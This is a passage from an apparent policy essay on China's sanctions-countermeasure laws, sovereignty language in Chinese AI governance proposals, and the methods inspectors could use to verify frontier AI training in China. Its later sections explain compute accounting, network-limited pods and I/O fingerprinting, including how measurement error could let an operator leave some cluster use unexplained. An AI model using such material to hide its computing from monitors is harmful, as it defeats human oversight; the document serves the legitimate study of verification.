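The result is a warning for anyone designing AI oversight, because an inspection body whose members had to vote before it could examine a suspected violation might never even discuss one.

### The laws for hitting back

In October 2019 Beijing had few formal means of retaliation. When asked about countermeasures, Geng replied, "are you looking forward to them?" and said a planned blacklist of foreign companies was still going through internal procedures. China issued the rules for that blacklist in September 2020 and has added to them in most years since.

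| Instrument | What triggers it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable entity list (September 2020) | A foreign company harms China's interests, discriminates against a Chinese company or breaks off normal business with it | Bans on trade and investment, fines, entry bans for staff |
| Blocking rules (January 2021) | A foreign law stops Chinese companies from dealing with third countries | An order not to comply, and lawsuits against those who do |
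| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (June 2021) | A foreign state suppresses China or discriminates against its people or companies, and interferes in its internal affairs | Entry bans, asset freezes and bans on business for those involved, and sometimes their families |
| Implementing rules for that law (March 2025) | Someone in China fails to carry out a countermeasure | Exclusion from public contracts, limits on trade, data transfers and travel |
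| Decree 834 (April 2026) | A foreign state, international organisation or company harms China's supply chains | Security investigations, trade restrictions, special fees |
| Decree 835 (April 2026) | A foreign state improperly applies its laws outside its territory | A "Malicious Entity List", fines, asset freezes, lawsuits |

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law puts the spokesmen's argument into statute by making interference in China's internal affairs part of the legal grounds for retaliating against a foreign measure. Officials can target anyone who directly or indirectly helps draft, decide on or carry out the measure. The law makes their decisions final, while a company on the American Entity List can at least sue BIS, as the textile company Esquel did.

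The blocking rules are poorly suited to the Xinjiang listings. They cover foreign laws that restrict Chinese companies' normal business with third countries, according to the law firm Paul Hastings, whereas the Entity List mostly stops sales from the United States to China. The commerce ministry issued no orders under the rules for more than five years. Its first, on 2 May 2026, concerned Iranian oil. It forbade anyone in China to recognise, enforce or comply with US sanctions that had frozen the assets of five Chinese refining companies, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

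The two 2026 decrees came from the State Council, China's cabinet, so they rank above the commerce ministry's own rules. *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) finds few entirely new ideas in them and describes them as organising and expanding tools that China had been building since 2020. One expansion closely resembles the American affiliates rule that BIS has suspended. Under Decree 835, officials can extend penalties from a listed organisation to any other that it controls or helped to set up or run, whereas the American rule set a fixed threshold of 50 per cent ownership.

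Decree 834 applies to foreign governments, and Article 14 also covers international organisations that impose discriminatory restrictions on China in breach of international law, according to the full translation in Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*. This could include an AI agency that tried to limit China's supply of chips under rules Beijing had not accepted.

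China has used these powers more sparingly than their breadth allows. The unreliable entity list has mostly hit defence companies that sold arms to Taiwan, according to WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026). Many of those companies sell almost nothing in China. In June 2026, after the Pentagon added names to its list of Chinese military companies, Beijing banned 46 American firms from government contracts. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs judged that this changed little, because most of the 46 were already under Chinese restrictions and the big arms makers among them had hardly any such contracts to lose. Fewer cases have concerned Xinjiang, but several targeted people whose work depends on information from China.

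### Penalties for collecting evidence

China imposed its first sanctions over Xinjiang in July 2020. They targeted American politicians, including Senators Marco Rubio and Ted Cruz, and the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, which reports on human rights in the country.

On 22 March 2021, hours after the European Union sanctioned four Xinjiang officials, Beijing sanctioned ten Europeans and four institutions, accusing them of harming its sovereignty and spreading "lies and disinformation". Five of the ten were members of the European Parliament and three sat in national parliaments. The other two were the scholars Adrian Zenz, whose estimates of the number of detainees had shaped the dispute, and Björn Jerdén, who ran a Swedish centre for research on China. Beijing barred the ten and their families from entering China, Hong Kong and Macau, and restricted them and associated institutions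 from doing business with China.

The institutions included the EU ambassadors' committee on security policy, the European Parliament's human rights subcommittee and the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, one of Europe's largest research centres on the country. MERICS mostly studied Chinese politics, technology and the economy, and had not led the investigation of the camps. Beijing was therefore punishing expertise on China beyond the dispute over Xinjiang. Four days later it sanctioned nine people and four organisations in Britain, including Jo Smith Finley, an academic who had studied Uyghurs for decades, and a barristers' chambers, some of whose members had written a legal opinion on the evidence.

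In May 2021 the European Parliament responded to China's sanctions by freezing its approval of an investment agreement that China had spent seven years negotiating, and said it would not consider the agreement while the sanctions lasted. In April 2025, as the two sides prepared for a summit, China lifted the measures against the parliament's members and its subcommittee, although the EU kept its own sanctions on the Xinjiang officials. The parliament's announcement did not cover MERICS or the scholars. Beijing had more to gain from legislators than from researchers because legislators could vote on a trade agreement.

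In December 2023 Beijing sanctioned Kharon under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Kharon is a Los Angeles company that traces corporate ownership and trade links for banks, exporters and governments. Beijing also sanctioned Kharon's director of investigations and a researcher who had worked at another data organisation, in Washington. The announcement came less than three weeks after new American sanctions over Xinjiang. According to Asia Business Daily's *US 'Xinjiang Human Rights' Sanctions... China Sanctions 2 US Companies and Individuals*, the foreign ministry accused Kharon of having long collected sensitive information about Xinjiang and of providing a basis for American sanctions. The wording does not show whether the ministry objected more to the collection of this information or to Washington's use of it.

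Other actions that year suggest that Beijing was also tightening control of information for its own sake. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. The city's statistics bureau later fined Mintz about $1.5 million for conducting surveys without approval. News reports linked the raid to the firm's work on forced labour in Xinjiang, though the authorities never confirmed this. That spring Chinese database companies also cut foreign subscribers off from some corporate records and academic papers. The Wall Street Journal attributed this partly to official alarm at American studies that had used such records to investigate Chinese military technology, so the concern apparently extended beyond research on repression.

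Beijing penalised PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, for acting on the evidence about Xinjiang. PVH had said in 2020 that it would stop using factories that worked with cotton from the region. In September 2024 the commerce ministry opened an investigation into whether the company had discriminated against Xinjiang products, and in February 2025 it put PVH on the unreliable entity list. According to Zhong Lun, the ministry found that PVH had broken off normal business with Chinese companies and treated them unfairly. A company in PVH's position has to keep Xinjiang cotton out of what it sells in America without appearing to boycott it in China. The ministry announced the listing on the day that new American tariffs on Chinese goods took effect, which suggests that cotton was not its only concern.

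Decree 834 may make it harder to gather evidence. Under Article 13, as the law firm Zhong Lun translates it, officials are to act against anyone whose investigation breaks other Chinese laws or rules, so an audit is not illegal merely because a foreign customer asked for it. The firm's summary describes the article more broadly, as a ban on unauthorised investigations of supply chains inside China and a direct answer to labour audits that foreign laws require. Even under the narrower wording, China's laws on espionage and data are broad enough to leave an auditor unsure what is allowed, and Mintz was fined under rules on surveys.

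In August 2026, five days after the United States expanded its forced-labour list, China's commerce ministry banned everyone in China from doing business or cooperating with six American organisations that check supply chains. The ministry said they had "assisted and supported" unlawful sanctions over Xinjiang, according to Xinhua's *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities* (2026).

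*No need to show courtesy to the enforcers and accomplices* (2026), an editorial in the nationalist Party newspaper Global Times, set out the charges in more detail. It accused two testing companies, Applied DNA Sciences and Stratum Reservoir, of presuming Chinese exporters guilty when they screened goods bound for the United States. It said that Altana Technologies used AI to trace Chinese supply chains and guide American customs officers. It claimed that Verite Group had fabricated a report on forced labour in Xinjiang cotton from material found online. (The official order, reproduced by the Shenzhen Commerce Bureau, gives an address in Virginia for Verite Group, so it is apparently not Verité, the better-known labour rights organisation in Massachusetts.) The editorial described the fifth organisation, the advocacy group Human Rights in China, as a "habitual offender" in interfering in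 China's affairs.

The editorial did not explain the case against the sixth organisation, the Responsible Business Alliance, whose listing may matter most to foreign companies. Electronics makers and other large manufacturers use the alliance's shared standard to audit working conditions in their suppliers' factories. A Chinese factory that arranges an audit with the alliance now risks breaking Chinese law. Morrison Foerster's *MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on China's Countermeasure List* (2026) warned of significant consequences for the many multinationals that rely on these audits in China.

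An importer can therefore be caught between American customs officers, who demand proof that goods are free of forced labour, and Beijing, which penalises organisations that gather such proof. The order may well hurt Chinese exporters that don't use forced labour, because they have lost some of the best-known ways of showing it. Beijing apparently considers that harm acceptable, or expects foreign companies to find auditors it prefers.

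These cases are the best evidence so far for the exposure explanation, because Beijing has repeatedly punished people for finding things out or helping others do so. But in the Kharon case and the August 2026 order, officials tied the information to American sanctions. On the same day as that order, the commerce ministry banned dealings with Compliance Testing, an American laboratory, in response to US Federal Communications Commission restrictions on Chinese electronics. Nobody accused the laboratory of investigating Xinjiang. A government that wanted to deter outsiders from helping Washington restrict Chinese trade would have punished many of the same organisations, whatever it thought about exposure. That motive fits the cases of MERICS and the European scholars less well, since they had no role in running sanctions.

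### Suspensions and delisting

Most of the penalties that Beijing has been willing to trade away came out of the 2025 tariff war. In November 2025 it lifted measures it had announced against some American companies that March, and suspended for a year others it had announced in April, according to CGTN's *China adjusts unreliable entity list measures for some U.S. firms* (2025). The April measures covered 11 companies on the unreliable entity list. China had also banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to another 16 American organisations, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported on 9 November that it would extend its suspension of that ban by two months. Washington extended its suspension of the affiliates rule at the same time.

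*China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) lists tariffs and port fees among the other Chinese measures on hold. PVH was in neither group of companies that got relief in November 2025, because the ministry had listed it in February of that year. The latest extension did not cover the August 2026 order against the six organisations either. Beijing has so far kept its penalties over Xinjiang apart from the trade truce, much as Washington has done with its sanctions on Xinjiang officials.

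Each government still accuses the other of breaking the spirit of the truce. The pause in Entity List additions was a real concession, since CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* found that BIS had made them every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. But a different department, Homeland Security, runs the forced-labour list, and it expanded that list on 31 July, a day after the two sides' trade negotiators held a video call. China's commerce ministry objected to both the timing and the accusation. Fortune (2026) reported that when the ministry retaliated on 5 August, it called its response restrained and warned that more would follow if Washington added restrictions.

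Beijing has asked for delisting since the start. In October 2019 the commerce ministry urged the United States to take the 28 organisations off the Entity List as soon as possible, according to CGTN's *China refutes U.S. entities blacklist over so-called abuse in Xinjiang* (2019). CGTN's *China's public security ministry firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on its institute* (2020) reported that the Ministry of Public Security made the same demand for its forensic institute in May 2020 and said the listing infringed the rights of Chinese institutions and companies. Beijing's one clear success came in 2023, when the United States delisted the institute in return for cooperation on fentanyl.

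Delisting was also the most common request one American visitor heard at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Chinese contacts were no longer very worried about tariffs and now complained mainly about export controls and blacklists. They wanted Washington to remove companies from its sanctions, export control and risk lists, and saw this as a gesture of good faith that would be easy to make and to understand. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against designations they considered unjustified. Huawei was not part of the request because it had accepted that it would stay on the lists permanently.

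Graylin does not mention anyone asking on behalf of Hikvision, SenseTime or the Xinjiang police. The account comes from one person's conversations at an AI industry event, where people naturally talked about chips and markets, so it is weak evidence of what the Ministry of Public Security wants. Still, delisting would restore access to American technology and remove a stigma that deters customers and investors, but it would not stop researchers abroad from studying satellite photographs of Xinjiang. The people Graylin met evidently cared a good deal about both the access and the stigma. Graylin reports that they were willing to cooperate with the United States on AI but doubted that it would honour an agreement.

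## How non-interference appears in China's AI governance proposals

Chinese diplomats invoke sovereignty both in their AI proposals and in the dispute over Xinjiang, but they mostly object to different things. Since 2020 they have objected to governments using technology to meddle in other countries' politics, and to rich countries keeping technology from everyone else. They have not explicitly objected to outsiders examining how a government regulates and uses AI at home, the objection one would expect from the exposure explanation.

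### Data before AI

On 8 September 2020 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed an eight-point Global Data Security Initiative. Under its main sovereignty clause, states should "respect the sovereignty, jurisdiction and governance of data of other States" (English text from the Cyber Policy Portal) and should not obtain data located in another country through companies or individuals without that country's permission.

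DigiChina's *Translation* (2020), part of a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, suggests that Wang Yi was aiming at the United States. It cites spying of the kind Snowden revealed and the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data that companies store overseas. It also notes similarities to the idea of cyber sovereignty.

The clause on data held abroad comes closer to restricting an AI inspector than anything in the later proposals. An inspector who copied training records in Shanghai without the Chinese government's consent would violate it, even if the operator helped. An inspection under a treaty would be allowed, because China would have consented by joining.

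The version of the initiative that China circulated at the United Nations also opposes mass surveillance, but only "against other States". A government can therefore log every car and electricity meter in one of its own regions and still comply. The Internet Governance Project's *China's data security initiative still stuck in the sovereignty box* (2020) observed that China and the United States both collected foreigners' data on a large scale, and that neither trusted the other to leave data abroad alone.

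### The 2023 initiative

Xi announced China's first general proposal for governing AI in October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which the foreign ministry published, first mentions sovereignty in a rule for suppliers, who should respect other countries' sovereignty and strictly obey their laws when providing AI products and services. In the Chinese text, suppliers should also accept the other country's legal jurisdiction, as Wang notes in the Jamestown Foundation analysis.

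The initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in "other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order". This explicit non-interference clause covers only interference carried out with AI. A foreign government would violate it by using AI to run fake accounts that stir up protests in Urumqi, but not by publishing a critical report on police software there.

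A separate paragraph on access to technology gives all countries, whatever their social system, equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct them, and condemns disrupting the AI supply chain through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures".

Towards the end, China calls for cooperation "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". This is the closest the text comes to protecting a country's own AI rules from outside scrutiny. A diplomat could quote it to object to an inspector's report on censorship. But the sentence is about how states should reach consensus, and a country can examine another's policies and still respect the differences.

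Other passages would help the critics. China asks developers and users of AI to avoid discrimination by ethnicity or belief, and calls for a timely response to "domestic and international ethical concerns". Software that picks out Uyghurs for the police would, on its face, fail the standard on discrimination. Beijing has endorsed a principle that foreigners could use to judge its police, but has given them no way to check whether the police follow it.

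### Guidance for developers

The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists AI risks and remedies. Its stated purpose is to carry out the 2023 initiative. One risk it lists is the use of AI to interfere in other countries' affairs. Another is that export restrictions will cut off chips and software, so the framework treats a shortage of American processors as an AI safety problem.

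The committee adopted version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025 to cover AI applications in every sector, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*. Version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, updated the classification of risks and recommended technical and administrative countermeasures, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The frameworks mainly guide Chinese organisations, so they are unlikely to set out Beijing's terms for foreign inspectors.

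### Sovereignty as a right to take part

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which the foreign ministry published that July, mentions sovereignty twice, once as one of several general principles and once in a call for a UN-centred system that respects "national sovereignty and developmental differences". The plan has no clause on internal affairs, but it asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The foreign ministry's *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), a programme for using AI in medicine, schools and industry, does not mention sovereignty and instead asks countries to act in light of their "national conditions".

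The deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu came closest to defining the term at the UN on 25 September 2025. The speech, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), sets out five principles for governing AI:

- sovereign equality
- the international rule of law
- multilateralism
- a people-centred approach
- a focus on real actions

Under sovereign equality, Ma spoke of every country's right to develop AI, share in decisions about it and benefit from the results, but he did not mention a right to be left alone. Under the rule of law, he called on countries to "resist the overstretching of the national security concept" and to stop AI from becoming an instrument of hegemony.

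On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, says the organisation respects "national sovereignty and civilizational diversity". The foreign ministry's summary, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), refers to the purposes of the UN Charter but does not mention sovereignty. A year before the signing, a commentary from the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) placed non-interference at the core of WAICO's mission.

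Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer who reviewed the WAICO agreement article by article, lists the organisation's functions as matching suppliers with customers, building skills, encouraging open-source work and aligning members' rules and technical standards, all in the civilian field. The list does not include inspecting members' AI or ruling on their laws, so the agreement has little need for a clause barring inspectors.

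### Fu Cong at the Security Council

At a Security Council meeting on AI and international security on 23 September 2026, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, had an obvious opportunity to object to outside scrutiny. France had called the meeting, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed it. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to draw up common rules within the UN and strengthen safeguards.

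According to Xinhua's summary of the speech, Fu said that every country had the right to choose its AI technologies, products and services based on its own needs and the market. He objected to exclusive "small circles" and to forcing countries to take sides, which he said would split technical standards and make systems incompatible. 界面新闻's *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* (2026) adds that he accused unnamed powers of politicising technology to protect their monopolies and seek "digital hegemony".

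Neither summary contains the words "sovereignty" or "internal affairs". Xinhua is unlikely to have left out a point that Beijing wanted the world to notice, even in a summary. Fu had a reason to be tactful because Xi was on his way to Washington for a state visit, although the phrase "digital hegemony" is not very tactful.

According to Xinhua's report on the other speakers, Russia's deputy ambassador did argue from national authority, saying that each state should decide for itself on the controls that keep AI under human command. Fu instead asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation against AI's risks, and for an early global framework with broad support.

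The right Fu claimed protects governments that want to buy Chinese AI despite American pressure, and it benefits China as the seller.

### What the clauses oppose

The table sorts the diplomatic texts by what they object to.

| Text | Meddling in other countries through technology | Withholding technology or forming blocs | Examining or judging a country's own AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data initiative, 2020 | Mass surveillance of other states; taking their data without permission | Calls for open and stable supply chains | Not named |
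| AI initiative, 2023 | Manipulating opinion; intervening in internal affairs | Exclusive groups, monopolies, unilateral coercive measures | Not named; asks for respect for different policies |
| Action plan, 2025 | Not named | Technology barriers | Not named; asks for respect for sovereignty and "developmental differences" |
| Ma's principles, 2025 | AI as an instrument of hegemony | Overstretched national security | Not named |
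| WAICO agreement, 2026, as summarised | Not named | Calls for an open, non-discriminatory environment | Not named; respects sovereignty and "civilizational diversity" |
| Fu's speech, 2026, as summarised | Not named | "Small circles", forcing countries to take sides | Not named |

Judging by the published versions and summaries, none of these texts explicitly opposes outside examination or judgement of a country's AI rules. A few phrases about sovereignty and national differences could cover it, and Beijing's lawyers would use them if they needed to. But complaints about access to technology are far more common and more specific. Diplomats writing for developing countries had good reason to lead with access and little reason to draw attention to a worry about scrutiny of China's police.

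### Before and after the first listings

If the Xinjiang sanctions shaped these proposals, their wording should differ from Beijing's statements before October 2019. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan is a poor basis for comparison, because it was an industrial strategy written for Chinese ministries and companies. Its short passage on global governance did not invoke sovereignty, and favoured international cooperation on laws and rules, and research into shared problems such as safety supervision.

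The cyber sovereignty statements are a better baseline, since Beijing addressed them to foreigners. In Wuzhen in 2015, Xi said that no country should pursue "cyber hegemony" or interfere in others' internal affairs, and that all countries should take part in governing the internet as equals. Earlier that year, China, Russia and four Central Asian states had sent the UN a draft code of conduct on information security. Under the code, states would promise not to use information technology to interfere in one another's affairs, and would work to stop others from exploiting dominance in core technologies. Most of the sovereignty language in the AI proposals therefore predates the listings, as does some of the resentment of technological dominance.

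The complaints about exclusive groups, unilateral coercive measures and overstretching the concept of national security are newer to China's technology proposals. "Unilateral coercive measures" was already a stock phrase in UN debates on sanctions, so Beijing only had to apply it to technology.

The phrase about overstretching national security is the best link to Xinjiang, because Zhao Lijian used it against the May 2020 listings, five years before Ma applied it to AI. But it fits Washington's move against Huawei in May 2020 at least as well, and that move had nothing to do with human rights.

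The data initiative also had several possible causes. It came 11 months after the first listings, and Wang Yi complained at its launch about rumours meant to smear others. But it came only a month after the US State Department expanded its "Clean Network" programme, which urged other countries to keep Chinese telecoms equipment, apps and cloud services out of their networks. A proposal on data security looks much more like a response to that programme than to a ban on selling parts to the Xinjiang police.

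The strongest rival explanation for the AI texts is the chip controls of October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China. Six weeks later, in a position paper on AI ethics, Beijing opposed exclusive groups and the malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development. Washington tightened the controls on 17 October 2023, and Xi announced the AI initiative the next day. The initiative would have taken longer than a day to draft, but the original controls had been in force for a year and could have influenced it.

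Chinese scholars explain the grievance in the same terms. In *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a Fudan University report for that year's AI conference in Shanghai, Yao, Jiang, Xin and colleagues (2026) describe American efforts to build a technological "small circle" without China. They cite joint research with allies and export limits on chips such as Nvidia's H200, and argue that smaller countries are pressed to choose a side. A sanctions listing of Hikvision puts much less pressure on Malaysia to choose a side than a chip alliance does.

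American restrictions on technology therefore probably changed the wording, but little of it can be traced to the Xinjiang sanctions specifically. The AI initiative, the action plan and Ma's speech do not repeat Wang Wenbin's accusation that Washington was using human rights as a pretext.

In 2015 Xi claimed that each country has the right to choose its own model of internet regulation. China's AI proposals contain only vaguer language about national differences, and by 2026 Fu was claiming a right to choose products. This counts against the idea that sanctions had made Beijing more anxious about outside judgement of its domestic rules, since one might expect a more anxious government to extend Xi's claim to AI and strengthen it. However, Beijing may assume that cyber sovereignty already covers AI, as it has never withdrawn the doctrine.

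### Invitations to common rules

The same proposals invite international rules that would limit every country's freedom, including China's. The 2023 initiative calls for testing and assessing AI systems according to their risk, and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. It supports discussions within the UN on setting up an international institution to govern AI. The 2025 action plan adds sharing information about safety risks and an emergency response to them. It also proposes platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments.

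Mutual recognition is a cautious form of cooperation. A Chinese laboratory would test a Chinese model, and other governments would accept the result. This would spare both Beijing and Washington foreign inspections, but it depends on trust that the two governments mostly lack.

Chinese leaders have been more direct about loss of control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that campaigns for a halt to the race towards superintelligence, collected their statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". In July 2026 Xi called for laws, technological monitoring and early warning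 to keep AI under human control. MIRI selected these statements because they were encouraging, so they show the most cooperative side of Chinese policy, but they come from the top of the government and span several years.

Guo announced the third version of the safety framework while answering a question about American technology leaders who wanted to slow AI down. He said that no country or company could solve the problem alone, and that safeguards against loss of control needed to be strengthened promptly. In Xinhua's report, he neither endorses nor dismisses a slowdown.

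None of these texts specifies who would check whether a country was telling the truth. Testing could mean a company examining its own model, a ministry examining the company, or foreigners examining both, and Beijing could support all of this language while accepting only the first two. Its vagueness about inspection is hard to read as a refusal, however, since most governments' AI declarations are equally vague.

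WAICO members must accept that they can be outvoted. The council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. If all 29 signatories were members and only the minimum number attended, 14 votes would be enough to pass a decision (Magliveras says 13). A government determined to make every decision about AI itself would have insisted on a veto. But China runs little risk in an organisation that it proposed and hosts, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

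The Fudan scholars Yao and colleagues want firm international red lines for dangers such as highly autonomous systems escaping control, with ways of tracing incidents and assigning responsibility. They see shared tests and incident reports as politically easy places to begin. They would let each country decide for itself how to handle privacy and the effects of AI on jobs. They do not speak for the government, but this division would suit it well, because foreigners could ask whether a Chinese model might escape human control while the privacy of people in Kashgar would remain a national matter.

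### A shield or a claim to equal standing

Wang interprets the sovereignty language as Beijing's way of protecting the Party's control at home by placing each state's law far above international human rights standards. Omissions in the proposals support this view. The action plan mentions protecting personal privacy but not free expression or access to information. Ludovika, the website of Hungary's University of Public Service, noted that statements about WAICO barely mentioned human rights. The 2020 data initiative opposed cross-border surveillance but did not address domestic surveillance.

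Wang also cites China's absence from agreements that it did not lead, but this evidence is mixed. China did not sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024, but at that stage only the council's members, the EU and countries that had helped to draft the text could sign. China declined to endorse a blueprint on military AI in Seoul the same month. Neither China nor the United States joined the declaration at the next summit in the series, in Spain in early 2026. China did sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British summit in 2023.

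The other reading of Beijing's proposals is more literal. Sovereignty means equal standing, so that poorer countries get a vote on the rules, access to the technology and freedom to buy from whom they like. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the offer as control over one's own digital infrastructure, based on open models that anyone can download and run. The offer became more appealing after Washington briefly forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its newest models. Zweifel-Keegan doubts how much independence it would bring, since a country that builds on Chinese models may come to depend on Chinese standards and hardware. Giving models away also shifts the cost of running them to the customer, which helps China because it is short of chips.

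Reading non-interference as a claim to equal standing among states explains more of the text than reading it as a shield against outside scrutiny. The first reading accounts for the attacks on blocs and barriers, Ma's definition of sovereign equality, and a membership drawn mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America. The second explains what the drafters left out, but omissions are weaker evidence because they have many causes.

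A clause requiring AI suppliers to obey the law of the country where they operate would let Kenya regulate a Chinese chatbot in Nairobi, but it would also let Beijing require any foreign chatbot in China to censor what Chinese law forbids.

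## What oversight of frontier training would show about AI inside China

How much a foreign inspector would learn about Chinese policing or censorship depends on the method of inspection, which China's proposals don't specify. The inspector would learn very little about either by counting chips, but could learn a lot by interviewing an engineer.

The methods exist mostly as designs, and Baker and colleagues describe many of them in detail. Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss similar methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and focus more on what inspectors could do with existing technology.

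### A cluster with computing left over

Several of the surveillance firms on the Entity List both train language models and analyse video for the police. SenseTime now earns most of its revenue from generative AI, and iFlytek builds the Spark language models. Hikvision has developed its Guanlan large models mainly to interpret what its cameras and sensors record.

The Shanghai company's cluster has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they run at 40 per cent of capacity on average:

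10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The company declares one training run of 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The remaining 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations are 29 per cent of its total. The company used most of these to answer chatbot users and run small experiments, and some to find faces and number plates in police video.

The police share is probably small. If the software performs 10¹¹ operations on each frame and processes five frames a second from each of 100,000 cameras, it performs about 4 × 10²³ operations in 90 days. That is just over 1 per cent of the total, or the work of about 125 chips. These figures are illustrative, and a large model that described each scene in words would need far more operations.

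The lower an agreement's limit on training, the more inspectors have to ask about a company's other computing. European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If the agreement used that limit, the leftover computation would be too small for a second prohibited run, and inspectors could stop there once they had added in the leftovers from the company's other clusters. If the limit were 10²⁴, the company would have to explain nearly 90 per cent of the leftover. It could still leave the police work unexplained, but only if the measurements were accurate to within about 2 per cent of the total, and Baker and colleagues expect them to be much less accurate.

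| Method | What inspectors receive | What they learn about the leftover computing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations | Number, type, owner and location of chips | Nothing about its use |
| Accounting for computation | Power readings, network limits, totals by type of work | That it was not a second large training run |
| Data-centre visits | A count of the chips and a look at the site | Police involvement, if something on site shows it |
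| Review of training records | Data, code and saved copies of the model | Nothing, unless the review extends to everyday use |
| Model evaluations | Test results | Nothing |
| Incident reports | Accounts of failures and misuse | Police work, if an incident involves it |
| Staff interviews | Employees' answers | Whatever the employee knows and is willing to tell |

### Chips and electricity

Chip declarations limit how much computation a cluster could have performed, which for this one is 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations over 90 days at full capacity. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement that only capped how much computing power each party owned would not require knowing what the chips were doing. Inspectors would check a sample of chips against the register without seeing any code.

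The register could still contain awkward entries, such as the name of a public security bureau or military institute that owned a large cluster. The chip types would show how many American processors had reached companies on the Entity List, which American officials would want to know for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

Accounting for computation means comparing what the chips did with what the operator says they did. Power meters give a rough total, but even an honest operator's figures may not match it. Chips often repeat calculations during training, because that takes less memory than storing the results. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run declared at 10²⁵ operations actually takes 1.5 × 10²⁵. At that ratio the Shanghai run would take 3.3 × 10²⁵, more than the whole cluster performed, so repeated calculations could explain all of the gap. To establish whether they do, the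 company would have to show how it had organised the run.

The inspectors' assumptions can also widen the gap. Baker and colleagues outline one approach that counts chip-hours and assumes that the operator trained efficiently. If inspectors assumed that training ran at 50 per cent of capacity, the declared run would account for 12.2 million of the cluster's 21.6 million chip-hours. The company would then have to explain 43 per cent of the chip-hours instead of 29 per cent.

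For a rule that covers only training, Baker and colleagues say it can be enough to establish how much computing went to training and how much to other purposes. Police video analysis is inference, so it would be counted with the chatbot under other purposes, and no one would need to identify the police.

Scher and Thiergart's most promising method for ruling out a large training run is to limit the network connections between chips. A large run needs thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chatbot can run on a small group. The operator would divide its chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Inspectors would check the network equipment and install cameras to make sure nobody changed it. The leftover computing in Shanghai equals about 2,900 chips, or 23 pods. If those pods had slow outside links throughout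 the 90 days, they could not have been part of a second large run, whatever else they were used for.

This method is poorly suited to police video. Scher and Thiergart warn that the limits might allow text but not images or video, which use more bandwidth. The company would probably have to ask for an exception and admit that it was processing video, though it would not have to say for whom.

In another method, an inspector reads the software once while it runs, records its pattern of power use, and afterwards checks only that the pattern stays the same. For the police pods, that first reading would show face recognition software.

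*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the link between the cluster and the outside world and recording fingerprints, short codes that identify pieces of data without containing them. The fingerprints would not show anyone the police footage, but inspectors would still need some way of checking a particular file itself to confirm what the cluster had done with it.

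### Visits

For thirteen years, beginning in the Cold War, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari use this case and data from 33 treaties to ask what an AI inspectorate would need. The inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for a banned missile. Inspectors in a data centre would find chips that can train a medical model or a cyberweapon equally well, so they would need much more information to judge whether a capability was dangerous.

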